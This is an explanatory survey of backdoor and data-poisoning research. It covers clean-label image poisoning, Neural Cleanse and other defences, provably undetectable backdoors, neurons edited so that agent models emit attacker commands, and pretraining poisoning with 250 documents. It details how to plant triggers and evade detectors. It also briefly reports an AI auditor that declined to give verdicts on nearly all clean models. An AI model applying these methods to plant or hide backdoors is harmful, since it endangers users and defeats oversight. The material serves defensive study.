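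Turner and colleagues made images harder to classify in two ways before adding the trigger. The first method used a generative adversarial network, a model that produces images, to blend each image slightly towards another class. The second added an adversarial perturbation, a small change computed to raise the loss of a separately trained classifier. Turner and colleagues kept the changes small enough that every image they inspected still matched its label.

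Perturbations worked better. With 75 poisoned images (0.15% of the training set), the attack succeeded more than half the time for five of the ten target classes. With a much fainter trigger, the attack needed about 300 images. After training with the faint trigger, the attacker could use the full-strength one at test time, which raised the success rate to nearly 100% for every class where the faint one had worked more than 20% of the time. Clean accuracy stayed at about 92%.

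The training loss supports their explanation. The network's loss on the poisoned images was low throughout training but stayed high on the same images without the trigger, so the network was relying on the trigger to classify the poisoned images.

An image can also be too hard to classify. Adding a little random noise to the poisoned images helped the attack, but adding a lot weakened it. Turner and colleagues suggest that a network trained on images with no recognisable content learns to use the trigger only when there are no other features to use. At test time, the trigger has to override the clear features of another class. Adversarial perturbations prepare the network for this because they add features of a wrong class, which the trigger has to outweigh during training.

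### Gradient matching with a hidden trigger

Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, kept the trigger out of the training data and still attacked models trained from scratch. They started from the gradient matching that Geiping and colleagues had used against single images and, like Saha, replaced the one target with many triggered images. The attacker adjusts P images of the target class to minimise

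$$1 - \cos\left( \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_{\Theta} \mathcal{L}(F_{\Theta}(x_i + \Delta_i), y^{*}), \; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_{\Theta} \mathcal{L}(F_{\Theta}(s_k \oplus \tau), y^{*}) \right),$$

where the *s*ₖ are source-class images and *y*\* is the target class. The second average is the direction in which training on mislabelled, triggered images would push the network. The poisoned images push it in a similar direction without containing the trigger.

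This alone succeeded 34% of the time on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training images poisoned. Two additions raised the rate to 85%. The attacker poisons the images with the largest gradients, which influence training most, and periodically retrains a surrogate network on the poisoned data so the match still holds once a network has learned from the poison. Clean accuracy was 92.2%, compared with 92.3% without poison. With 50 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 25% of the time. On ImageNet, with 0.05% of the images poisoned, it succeeded 44% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by about two points. Results varied widely between pairs of classes.

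In the same from-scratch test, averaged over three networks, Sleeper Agent succeeded 80.5% of the time, Saha's attack 4.1% and Turner's 3.7%. Turner's figure may be too low. Souri and colleagues faded the trigger to fit their limit on pixel changes, and they reused code from Schwarzschild and colleagues, whose recreation of the attack put the trigger in one corner. That recreation succeeded 86% of the time, but only 1% when the victim randomly flipped and cropped the training images. Turner and colleagues had already found that flipping and cropping defeat a one-corner trigger but strengthen the attack when the trigger is in all four corners.

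Saha reported success rates of 56.3% on random pairs of ImageNet classes and 57.2% on hand-picked pairs. Souri and colleagues also describe the attack as effective only on hand-picked pairs, which these results don't support.

### Generating better images to poison

Sleeper Agent chooses the best images to poison from an existing dataset. Souri, Bansal and colleagues generated new images instead in *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024). A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They steered this process weakly with the gradient-matching objective, so that each result looked like an ordinary image of the target class but needed little further change to become an effective poison. They then applied Sleeper Agent to these images and kept the best.

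With 50 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 47.7% of the time, compared with 29.1% for Sleeper Agent alone and about 1% each for Saha's and Turner's attacks. With 25 images, it succeeded 35.3% of the time, compared with 13.4% for Sleeper Agent.

Generated images helped Saha's attack in the fine-tuning scenario too, raising its success rate with 50 poisoned images from 1.5% to 17.6%. The 1.5% is far below the 39.5% that Saha reported for the same number of poisoned images, but the victim model here was a ResNet-18 with ten classes rather than an AlexNet with two.

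People labelled the generated images correctly 96.8% of the time, compared with 93% for real CIFAR-10 images. But they saw the images before the attacker's last pixel changes, so the test doesn't fully establish that the final poisoned images look clean. The attacker also needs most of the victim's training set to train the diffusion model.

### What a fixed feature extractor changes

Saha's attacker can check the poison before releasing it, because the feature extractor won't change and a collision measured on the attacker's computer will still be there when the victim trains the final layer. Making 100 poisoned images took about five minutes on one graphics processor. The Sleeper Agent attacker has to predict how a network the victim hasn't trained yet will respond throughout its training, which is why retraining the surrogate helps so much.

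The same fixed extractor limits Saha's attack to one network. When the victim trains from scratch, the starting weights are random, so an attack can't depend on particular weights. Such attacks carry over better to other networks.

| | Hidden trigger | Hard-to-classify images | Sleeper Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's training | Last layer or layers, on a fixed extractor | From scratch | From scratch |
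| Trigger in the poisoned images? | No | Yes, sometimes faint | No |
| What the attacker works with | The victim's own extractor | A separate classifier or image generator | One or more surrogate networks |
| Success when the victim uses another network | 2% | 86%, on a related network | 30% with one surrogate, 54% with several kinds |

The figures come from different setups, so they are a more reliable guide to how well each attack transfers than to which attack is strongest. Cinà and colleagues group Turner's attack with Saha's as feature collision, but Turner's poisoned images don't imitate triggered ones. In Turner's attack, the victim's network has to learn the trigger from images that show it, so the attacker doesn't need to know the network's weights.

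### How defences fared

Filtering the training data did little against Saha's attack. For each of ten ImageNet pairs, the spectral signatures filter removed 135 images from a training set that contained 100 poisoned ones. It caught 8 poisoned images in one pair, 55 in another and none in the other eight. This is surprising, because if the poisoned images' features had perfectly matched their targets, they would lie among the source class, far from the clean images with the same label. Saha and colleagues found little separation between the poisoned and clean images, so the optimisation had probably moved the poisoned images only part of the way.

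The two attacks based on gradient matching were more exposed to the same filter. The table gives attack success and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Sleeper Agent, 500 poisoned images: success / accuracy (%) | Guided diffusion, 50 poisoned images: success / accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3 / 92.2 | 47.7 / 92.2 |
| Spectral signatures | 37.2 / 89.9 | 16.2 / 90.1 |
| Activation clustering | 15.2 / 72.4 | – |
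| Differentially private training | 13.1 / 70.0 | 27.7 / 91.5 |
| Training on blends of two images | 69.8 / 91.3 | 24.4 / 91.7 |

Spectral signatures more than halved Sleeper Agent's success while lowering accuracy by about two points. Most other defences either failed to stop the attack or reduced accuracy too much, which Souri and colleagues concluded was true of all of them. Spectral signatures also cut the success of the 2024 guided diffusion attack by two thirds, and blending the training images halved it with almost no loss of accuracy, although the 2024 paper claims that its attack gets past all seven defences tested.

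A defence for models trained on collected data has also weakened Turner's attack. *HaS-Nets* (2020) reports that it reduced the success rate of the version based on a generative network from 93% to 12% on CIFAR-10, with a quarter of the target class poisoned.

Newer clean-label attacks are stronger. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reached a success rate of up to 95.72% on CIFAR-10 with only 20 poisoned images and no surrogate network. Its poisoned images contain the trigger, a faint pattern across the whole image, so the attack resembles Turner's more than Saha's. None of the defences tested consistently removed the backdoor without a substantial loss of accuracy.

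In *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), none of the methods tested could identify which class the attacker had targeted with Narcissus, another recent clean-label attack. The paper's defence could remove the backdoor once the researchers supplied the target class.

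## Checking a delivered model for a hidden trigger

Filters such as spectral signatures need the training data. A customer who orders a model from an untrusted company, as in BadNets, or downloads one from a public collection has only the finished model and some clean images. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) describes a test for this customer that can reveal whether the model has a backdoor, which class the backdoor targets and roughly what the trigger looks like. The customer can then use the recovered trigger to repair the model.

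### Why a backdoor leaves a trace

A backdoor normally has to work on any input. For example, a small sticker might make a backdoored model classify every road sign as a speed limit sign. In a model without a backdoor, a single pattern would usually have to cover much more of the picture to have the same effect, because it would have to outweigh the features that distinguish the signs, such as an octagonal or triangular shape.

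Let δ with the subscript ∀→*i* be the size of the smallest change that makes the model put every input into class *i*. If an attacker has planted a trigger *T*ₜ for class *t*, Wang and colleagues expect

$$\delta_{\forall \to t} \;\leq\; |T_t| \;\ll\; \min_{i \neq t} \delta_{\forall \to i}.$$

The first inequality follows from the definition, at least for a backdoor that works on every input, because the trigger is itself a change that moves every input into class *t*. The second inequality is an assumption, which holds if the attacker chose a small trigger and the other classes have no accidental shortcuts.

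The customer doesn't know which class to suspect, so the test treats each class in turn as the possible target. For each one, it searches for a pattern Δ and a mask *m*, which sets how strongly the pattern replaces each pixel:

$$A(x, m, \Delta)_{i,j} = (1 - m_{i,j})\, x_{i,j} + m_{i,j}\, \Delta_{i,j}.$$

This is Chen's blending formula with a separate blend ratio for every pixel. For the class *y*ₜ, the search solves

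$$\min_{m, \Delta} \; \sum_{x \in X} \ell\big(y_t, f(A(x, m, \Delta))\big) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} m_{i,j},$$

where *f* is the model, ℓ the loss and *X* the customer's clean images. The first term falls as more images with the pattern get the label *y*ₜ. The second adds up the mask values, so it favours patterns that cover few pixels. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that the pattern worked on more than 99% of the images.

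### The outlier score

A model with N classes yields N candidate patterns, and a real trigger should be much smaller than the rest. To measure this, Wang and colleagues take the mask total *s*ᵢ for each class and calculate an anomaly index:

$$\text{index}_i = \frac{|s_i - \operatorname{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}, \qquad \text{MAD} = \operatorname{median}_j |s_j - \operatorname{median}(s)|.$$

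The MAD, or median absolute deviation, measures how much the totals typically vary. Unlike the standard deviation, it hardly changes if one total is extreme. The factor 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as the standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution. The test flags a class if its index is above 2 and its pattern's total is below the median.

Suppose a model recognises seven kinds of sign, and the attacker has planted a 16-pixel sticker that makes it output "speed limit".

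| Class | Stop | Speed limit | Warning | Yield | No entry | Roundabout | One way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask total | 72 | 16 | 64 | 81 | 60 | 75 | 70 |
| Distance from the median (70) | 2 | 54 | 6 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Anomaly index | 0.2 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0 |

The MAD is 6, so the denominator is about 8.9 and the index for "speed limit" is 54 / 8.9, or 6.1. If the attacker had used a bigger sticker and the search had returned a mask total of 55, the index would have been 1.7 and the model would have passed.

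### Detection results

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. They made four with the BadNets method, using a white square that covered about 1% of the image as the trigger. One of these classified digits, one classified German road signs, and two classified faces from different collections. The other two were face recognition models backdoored with an earlier attack by Liu and colleagues, which designs the trigger to activate particular neurons. All six models had an anomaly index above 3, while their clean counterparts were all below 2.

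That is a perfect score on a small sample, but the test was less precise at identifying the target class. In a model that recognised 1,283 people, it flagged the right person and 23 others. Wang and colleagues argue that these false alarms do little harm, because the flagged classes are easier to attack and repairing them reduced accuracy by less than 1%. The false alarms might matter more to a customer deciding whether to accuse a supplier. The TrojAI programme later had the same difficulty separating planted triggers from accidental ones.

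In the four BadNets models, the recovered pattern appeared in the same place as the original trigger, though it was sometimes much smaller. For one 576-pixel square trigger, the recovered pattern had a mask total of 171. In Liu's models, the recovered patterns looked different from the original triggers and appeared elsewhere in the image. One had a mask total of 311, compared with 3,481 for the attacker's trigger. The recovered patterns still worked more than 97.5% of the time. The search looks for the smallest pattern that activates the backdoor, which may differ from the attacker's trigger.

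The search took 14.6 seconds per class on one graphics processor, or 5.2 hours for the 1,283 people. Wang and colleagues cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping early and running the full search on only 200 classes.

### Repairing the model

The customer can use a recovered pattern to find the neurons that respond to the trigger and prune them, meaning set their output to zero. In the road sign model, the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that responded most strongly were enough to produce the backdoor behavior. Wang and colleagues still had to prune about 30% of the layer to disable the backdoor, because other neurons could also produce that behavior. This pruning lowered accuracy by 5 points. Pruning the last convolutional layer instead worked better in all four BadNets models.

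Pruning failed on one of Liu's models. After the researchers removed 30% of the neurons, the recovered pattern worked only 10.1% of the time, but the attacker's original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A customer can test a repair only with the recovered pattern, so this model would have looked almost fixed.

Unlearning was more reliable. Wang and colleagues took a clean sample, usually 10% of the training data, and added the recovered pattern to a fifth of its images while keeping the correct labels. They then trained the model on this sample for one more pass. Afterwards, the attacker's original trigger worked at most 6.7% of the time in any of the six models, and accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. The same training without the recovered pattern left the four BadNets backdoors working more than 93% of the time.

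### Larger triggers and more targets

An attacker who knows about the test can try to break its assumptions, most simply by using a larger trigger. On 32×32 road sign images, the test stopped working when the white square was larger than 14×14 pixels, about a fifth of the picture. The test could find larger triggers in models with more classes, including squares that covered up to 39% of the image in the 1,283-person model.

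A white square that size is conspicuous, but a faint pattern over the whole image isn't, even when its mask total is as large. The mask total is therefore a poor measure of what a person would notice. For example, Chen's cartoon at a blend ratio of 0.2 would have a mask total of about 205 on a 32×32 image, slightly more than a solid 14×14 square (196). The search might still find a more compact pattern with the same effect, as it did for Liu's models.

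An attacker can also evade the outlier test by planting many backdoors. If most classes have one, small patterns are normal and none is an outlier. In the road sign model, the score became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 classes had their own trigger. The search still recovered all the triggers, so a cautious customer could inspect the patterns by eye or make the model unlearn all of them.

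### Backdoors limited to some source classes

The search looks for a pattern that works on nearly all the customer's images, so it can miss a sticker that affects only stop signs, which Wang and colleagues call a partial backdoor. In that case, the smallest pattern that makes the model label every sign "speed limit" may be as large as in a model without a backdoor.

A customer can still find the trace by examining one source class at a time. Wang and colleagues searched every pair of source and target classes in a digit model with one partial backdoor, and found the backdoor. Searching every pair multiplies the computing time by the number of classes, so the 5.2-hour search of the 1,283-person model would take about 278 days. They suggest that testing groups of classes together could reduce this factor from N, the number of classes, to log N, but they didn't evaluate this.

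In return, the attacker has to accept a trigger that works only on a chosen class, and has to know in advance which class that will be. The attacker may also need to add stickered photographs of other signs with their correct labels, so that the network doesn't learn to react to the sticker on every sign. These limits matter little to someone who only wants cars to miss stop signs, but they defeat the purpose for an insider who wants to let various outsiders through a door.

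### Triggers that differ from image to image

A backdoor with an input-specific trigger can still work on every image. The small change that activates it differs from image to image, so no single mask and pattern works on all of them. Warping has a similar effect because it moves pixels instead of replacing them. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) points out that existing methods assume a static pattern of pixels and so miss triggers such as a change of artistic style.

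These triggers take more effort to use but do not narrow the scope of the attack. The attacker has to run the trigger-generating network that Abbasi and colleagues describe and also teach the model to ignore triggers made for a different image. Otherwise, the search could still find a trigger that works on other images too. This is feasible for a company that controls the training, but much harder for someone who can only add a few photographs to a dataset. The attacker also has to edit each image, so a sticker bought in advance would not work.

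### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Defenders could respond with a test for warps or generated patterns, and attackers could then switch to another kind of trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) ask whether an attacker could plant a backdoor that no test would detect. They imagine a bank that hires a company to train a loan approval model. The company secretly keeps the ability to get any application approved by changing it slightly, such as by altering the last digits of the amount, and sells this as a service.

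Their definition compares two training procedures. Honest training returns a classifier *h* that outputs 1 or −1. Dishonest training returns a classifier *h̃* together with a secret key, and the key makes it possible to turn any input *x* into a nearby input *x*′ with

$$\tilde{h}(x') = -\tilde{h}(x).$$

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the model, can tell which of the two procedures produced a given model. Black-box undetectability covers algorithms that can only send inputs to the model and look at its outputs, while white-box undetectability covers those that can also read every weight.

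The black-box construction works for any classifier. It uses digital signatures, which are codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can compute. The attacker adds a signature checker alongside the original classifier. The checker treats one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the classifier's answer.

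Without the key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored and original models differ. The proof assumes only that there exist one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The trigger is also specific to each input, because a signature is valid only for its own message. Someone who has seen many triggered inputs still can't make a new one.

Goldwasser and colleagues show that a small network of about four layers can perform the check, but they don't prove that this checker is hidden from someone who reads the weights. A customer who specified the architecture, as the customer in BadNets does, might notice the extra part.

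The white-box construction hides the backdoor from such a reader too, but only in particular models. One is a network with a single hidden layer of cosines:

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\left( \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x \rangle + b_i)\big) \right).$$

Honest training draws the weight vectors *g*ᵢ at random and learns only the output weights *w*ᵢ from the data. The attacker draws the *g*ᵢ from a slightly different distribution, chosen so that adding a secret vector *k* to the input shifts every cosine by about half a period. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the answer:

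$$\langle g_i, k \rangle \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \;\; (\text{mod } 1) \;\; \text{for all } i \quad \Rightarrow \quad h(x + k) = -h(x).$$

The rest of the training follows the normal procedure and uses the customer's own data. Distinguishing the attacker's vectors from random ones requires solving a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, which is as hard as certain lattice problems that post-quantum cryptography depends on. A similar construction for random networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a more common type of neuron, relies on the assumption that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard.

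Because the vector *k* is the same for every input, this backdoor leaves the kind of trace that Neural Cleanse is designed to find, a single small change that flips every classification. The proof means that no efficient search can use that trace to tell backdoored models from clean ones unless it can also solve the lattice problem. The backdoor's weakness is that anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract the two to get *k*, then use it on any other input.

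### What the proofs leave open

Some backdoors can be detected, and Neural Cleanse found six, but no efficient test can catch every backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that under standard cryptographic assumptions "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", which is true in the worst case.

The white-box proofs also don't cover networks that learn their features through gradient descent, including nearly all the image classifiers in the experiments above. An attacker could plant the same backdoor in a network's random starting weights, but it's an open question whether the backdoor would survive training. It's also unknown whether a backdoor can be both white-box undetectable and impossible for observers to copy.

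The proofs also don't help an attacker who can only poison data. Goldwasser and colleagues take the success of spectral signatures as a sign that poisoning probably leaves detectable evidence.

### Neutralising a backdoor without finding it

If a customer can't rule out a backdoor, they can try to make it useless. Goldwasser and colleagues consider doing this at three points.

During training, the supplier could produce a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed procedure on the agreed data. Such proofs exist in principle, but producing one takes considerably more work than the training itself. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers, because the cosine attack changes nothing else. It would help only customers who need computing power, because customers paying for expertise have no agreed procedure to check against.

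After delivery, the customer could train the model a little further to try to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can block this too, by converting any network into one that produces identical outputs but has a gradient of zero for every loss function, so further training changes nothing. That would protect the backdoor, but a customer who tried to adapt the model to new data would notice that training had no effect.

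The third option applies when the model is in use. The customer adds random noise of size σ to the input, runs the model on several noisy copies and averages the outputs. Two inputs much closer together than σ produce almost the same set of noisy copies, so they get almost the same average. A trigger much smaller than σ therefore has almost no effect in any model, however the attacker hid it. The averaged answers stay accurate only if the true labels vary smoothly between nearby inputs, but the customer can check accuracy on clean data.

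The noise level σ is hard to choose because more noise neutralises larger triggers but lowers accuracy. An attacker who knows σ can design a trigger too large for the noise to neutralise, and a bright sticker may be too large even if the attacker doesn't know σ. The method is best suited to faint changes, which a person would miss.

### Backdoors written directly into the weights

Goldwasser's attacker interferes before training, but an attacker can also edit a finished model. Dumford and Scheirer (2020) planted backdoors in image classifiers this way, without poisoned data or retraining, as did Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) with their "handcrafted" backdoors. In *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft did the same with language models that act as agents, writing commands that software carries out. They call their method Lazarus.

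Lazarus uses dormant neurons, whose removal hardly changes the model's predictions. They resemble the idle neurons that Gu and colleagues suspected of containing backdoors. Every neuron in the model's last feed-forward layer adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state, scaled by how active the neuron is. Lazarus rewrites a few dormant neurons so that they stay almost inactive on ordinary text. When the trigger appears, each one makes the model more likely to produce one token, or word fragment, of the attacker's command, so a seven-token command needs about seven neurons. Even a short command can do great damage, because it can download and run a longer program.

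In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model for command-line work, the researchers edited seven of more than 12,000 neurons in that layer, using 23 recorded sessions to set the weights. The backdoor worked in at least 98.8% of test sessions with the trigger, and the command never appeared in the ordinary sessions they tested. In the larger Qwen3.6-27B, editing six neurons gave a success rate of 51.0% with 23 recorded sessions and 83.7% with 2,393.

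These rates measure how often the model predicts the command in recorded sessions, not how often an agent running on its own carries it out. In November 2026, Kobie reported in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

Filters for training data can't find a backdoor made by editing the model directly, because there is no poisoned data. But the edited neurons have unusual weights. Zeng and colleagues built a detector from five measurements of the last layer, such as how large a neuron's weights are compared with those of its neighbours and how closely its output points towards a single token. The detector doesn't need the original model for comparison. It caught 91.4% of the edited models in the test set, with a false positive rate of 9.7%.

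Those percentages are 32 of 35 edited models and 3 of 31 clean ones. The edited models were all versions of three base models, and the detector was trained on other versions of the same three, so it might do worse on a new base model or a different kind of edit. The false alarms would also be a burden on a public website. If 10 of the site's 10,000 models had such a backdoor, the detector would catch about 9 of them and also flag about 970 clean models.

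The researchers also gave each model to an AI auditor, which had two hours to inspect the weights and run the model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra identified 83 of 114 edited models but declined to give a verdict on 102 of the 103 clean ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cleared 96 of the clean models but also 47 of the edited ones. An earlier Claude model came up with the attack's central idea in February 2026.

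### Recovering triggers from language models

Neural Cleanse can try every class because a classifier has a short list of outputs. A language model can write anything, so the defender rarely knows what behaviour to search for. The trigger is also harder to find, because text can't change by small amounts as pixels can, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ different three-token triggers.

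In 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft tried to avoid this search with a scanner called Trigger-in-the-Haystack. A language model memorises some of its training text, possibly including the poisoned examples. The scanner therefore has the suspect model generate text without a prompt and looks for the trigger in the output.

This should work best when the trigger is a fixed string that recurs in the poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea on a semantic trigger, one defined by meaning instead of exact words. The backdoor activated when a user seemed obsessed with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated was related to the trigger. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, which wouldn't have activated the backdoor. The test covered only one model and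 didn't use Microsoft's full scanner, but it shows that memorisation may reveal little about a trigger with no fixed wording.

A method that assumes the defender already knows the bad behaviour also failed to reliably find semantic triggers. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for changes to the model's internal state that produce the behaviour, then tried to interpret those changes as a description of the trigger. This worked in models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

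A defender may not need the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also make backdoored models give harmful answers. Similarly, Neural Cleanse recovered patterns that differed from the attacker's. However, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compared detection methods on many kinds of backdoor and found that some methods could flag a poisoned model, but none could reliably reveal what the backdoor was.

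### Steering a model away from its backdoor

Another approach is to suppress the backdoor while the model runs, without knowing the trigger. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to a model's internal state to push its behaviour in some direction. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues used activation steering to try to switch off the backdoors in 16 language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their work is meant for people who download "abliterated" models, which somebody has altered to stop them refusing requests. More than 9,000 models on the website Hugging Face have that word in their names, and most come from individual uploaders.

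The researchers built their main steering direction from six questions that Anthropic had used in earlier work on detecting backdoored models, but it worked no better than random directions. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without also breaking them. A direction built from the trigger itself did better, but a user who already knew the trigger would have little need for it. Multiple-choice tests could also miss the damage that steering did to the models' written answers, so these tests can't show on their own that a defence is harmless.

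Recognising a trigger and acting on it may involve different parts of a model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied harmless backdoors that make a model switch from English to French or German. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing some other features did suppress it.

A user who has the original version of a fine-tuned model can compare the two. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared each neuron in fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the base model, and found that this helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours, including in models with planted backdoors. But fine-tuning changes a model even when nobody has planted a backdoor, so the auditor has to work out what each difference does. The comparison also won't reveal a backdoor that was already in the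 original.

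## A language model pretrained on 250 poisoned documents

A backdoor can enter a language model during pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training. The developer starts with random weights, as when training an image classifier from scratch, and trains the model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, much of it copied from the public web. The attacker may control a few web pages but has no control over the training process.

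In October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published what was then the largest experiment on this attack, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor with 250 documents in every size of model they tested, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

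### From a wrong label to a different behaviour

A language model is a classifier that runs over and over. It reads the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Pretraining minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta) = -\sum_{t} \ln p_{\Theta}(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where *x*ₜ is the *t*-th token of a training document. An image classifier's loss has the same form, with a label in place of the next token. Nobody has to add labels to the text, because each document supplies its own. Anyone who writes a web page therefore controls both the inputs and the labels in it.

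To write a reply, the model chooses a token, adds it to the text and predicts again. A trigger that changes one prediction also changes the text on which all later predictions depend. In an image classifier, a backdoor flips a label, but in a language model it can switch the whole reply to another kind of behaviour:

$$p_{\Theta}(y \mid x \oplus \tau) \approx q(y \mid x).$$

Here *y* is the continuation of a prompt *x*, τ is the trigger and *q* is the attacker's chosen way of continuing.

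In the main experiment, the backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (a short tag containing the word "SUDO") and several hundred random tokens. This is a denial-of-service attack, because the model becomes useless whenever the trigger appears, for example on a web page it has to read. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests can't be measured at that stage, because a model that hasn't yet learned to refuse answers them anyway.

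### Seventy-two models

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given computing budget. To vary the amount of data independently of model size, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset and ran every combination with three random seeds, which produced 72 models.

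They measured gibberish by its perplexity. For a text of T tokens, this is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right).$$

If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Random tokens have a higher perplexity than fluent text. Souly and colleagues gave each model 300 ordinary passages to continue, with and without the trigger, and compared the two perplexities. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the increase at which they noticed the text getting worse.

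With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. The attack failed at every size with 100 documents. Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens in the largest dataset.

The table gives Anthropic's approximate figures for the rise in perplexity at or near the end of training. The last column shows how many documents of the same length would make up 0.1% of the data, the share that an earlier study, *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), let its attacker control.

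| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of the data | Rise in perplexity with 250 documents | Documents in a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 | 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 410–520 | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 | 155,000 |

The share of poisoned data did not determine how strong the backdoor was. The smallest model had the weakest backdoor, although its share of poisoned data was more than 20 times the largest model's.

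The researchers tested no number of documents between 100 and 250, so the minimum needed could be lower than 250. When the backdoor appeared during training gives a better idea of the threshold. According to Anthropic, perplexity began to climb steeply in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and in the 600-million-parameter model after about 150 to 250. The larger models may therefore have come close to learning the backdoor from 100 documents.

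### Why the count matters more than the percentage

If an attack requires a fixed percentage of the training data, the attacker has to write more poisoned documents as datasets grow. Poisoning 0.1% of a ten-trillion-token dataset would take about six million documents of this length, but if the attack requires a fixed number, 250 would still be enough. Larger datasets also draw on more of the web, which gives the attacker more places to put the poisoned documents.

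Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models make up for the extra clean data by learning from fewer examples. This can't be the whole explanation, because models of the same size needed about the same number of poisoned documents even when the amount of clean data varied fourfold.

A simpler reason may be that ordinary web pages, like photographs without a sticker, don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change how the model responds to it. A fixed count also fits Manoj and Blum's theory of excess capacity. In a real network, though, the backdoor shares weights with everything else the model learns, so clean training can still weaken it.

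Percentages do matter for indiscriminate poisoning, where the poison competes with clean data over the same inputs. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained language models with a share ε of corrupted tokens and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. It roughly followed a power law,

$$\Delta(\varepsilon) \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

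where *C* and *a* depended on the model's size and how long it had trained. They used larger shares of poison than the backdoor studies and did not test any triggers.

### Switching from English to German

Producing gibberish is an unusually crude behaviour, so Souly and colleagues also tried to make a model switch from English to German. They used Pythia, a family of public models whose developers released copies saved throughout training, so the researchers could resume pretraining from a saved copy instead of starting again. In each poisoned example, they put a three-word trigger at a random point in an English text and replaced the next 300 tokens with a German translation.

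In one experiment, researchers resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point and varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, whatever the share.

A model updates its weights once per batch of examples, and the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when more of each batch was poisoned. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model must go through a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data before the attack works. A hundred poisoned examples produce only one such update if they are all in one batch, but ten if they are spread over ten batches. An attacker whose documents are scattered across a huge dataset would get nearly one update per document.

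In another test, the researchers resumed Pythia's training from three checkpoints, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches, using only fully poisoned batches. The attack reached a high success rate after four batches in every case, so the amount of clean text the model had already seen made little difference. This is good evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage. But four batches of 1,024 examples contain about 4,100 examples, so the test doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough to teach the German backdoor.

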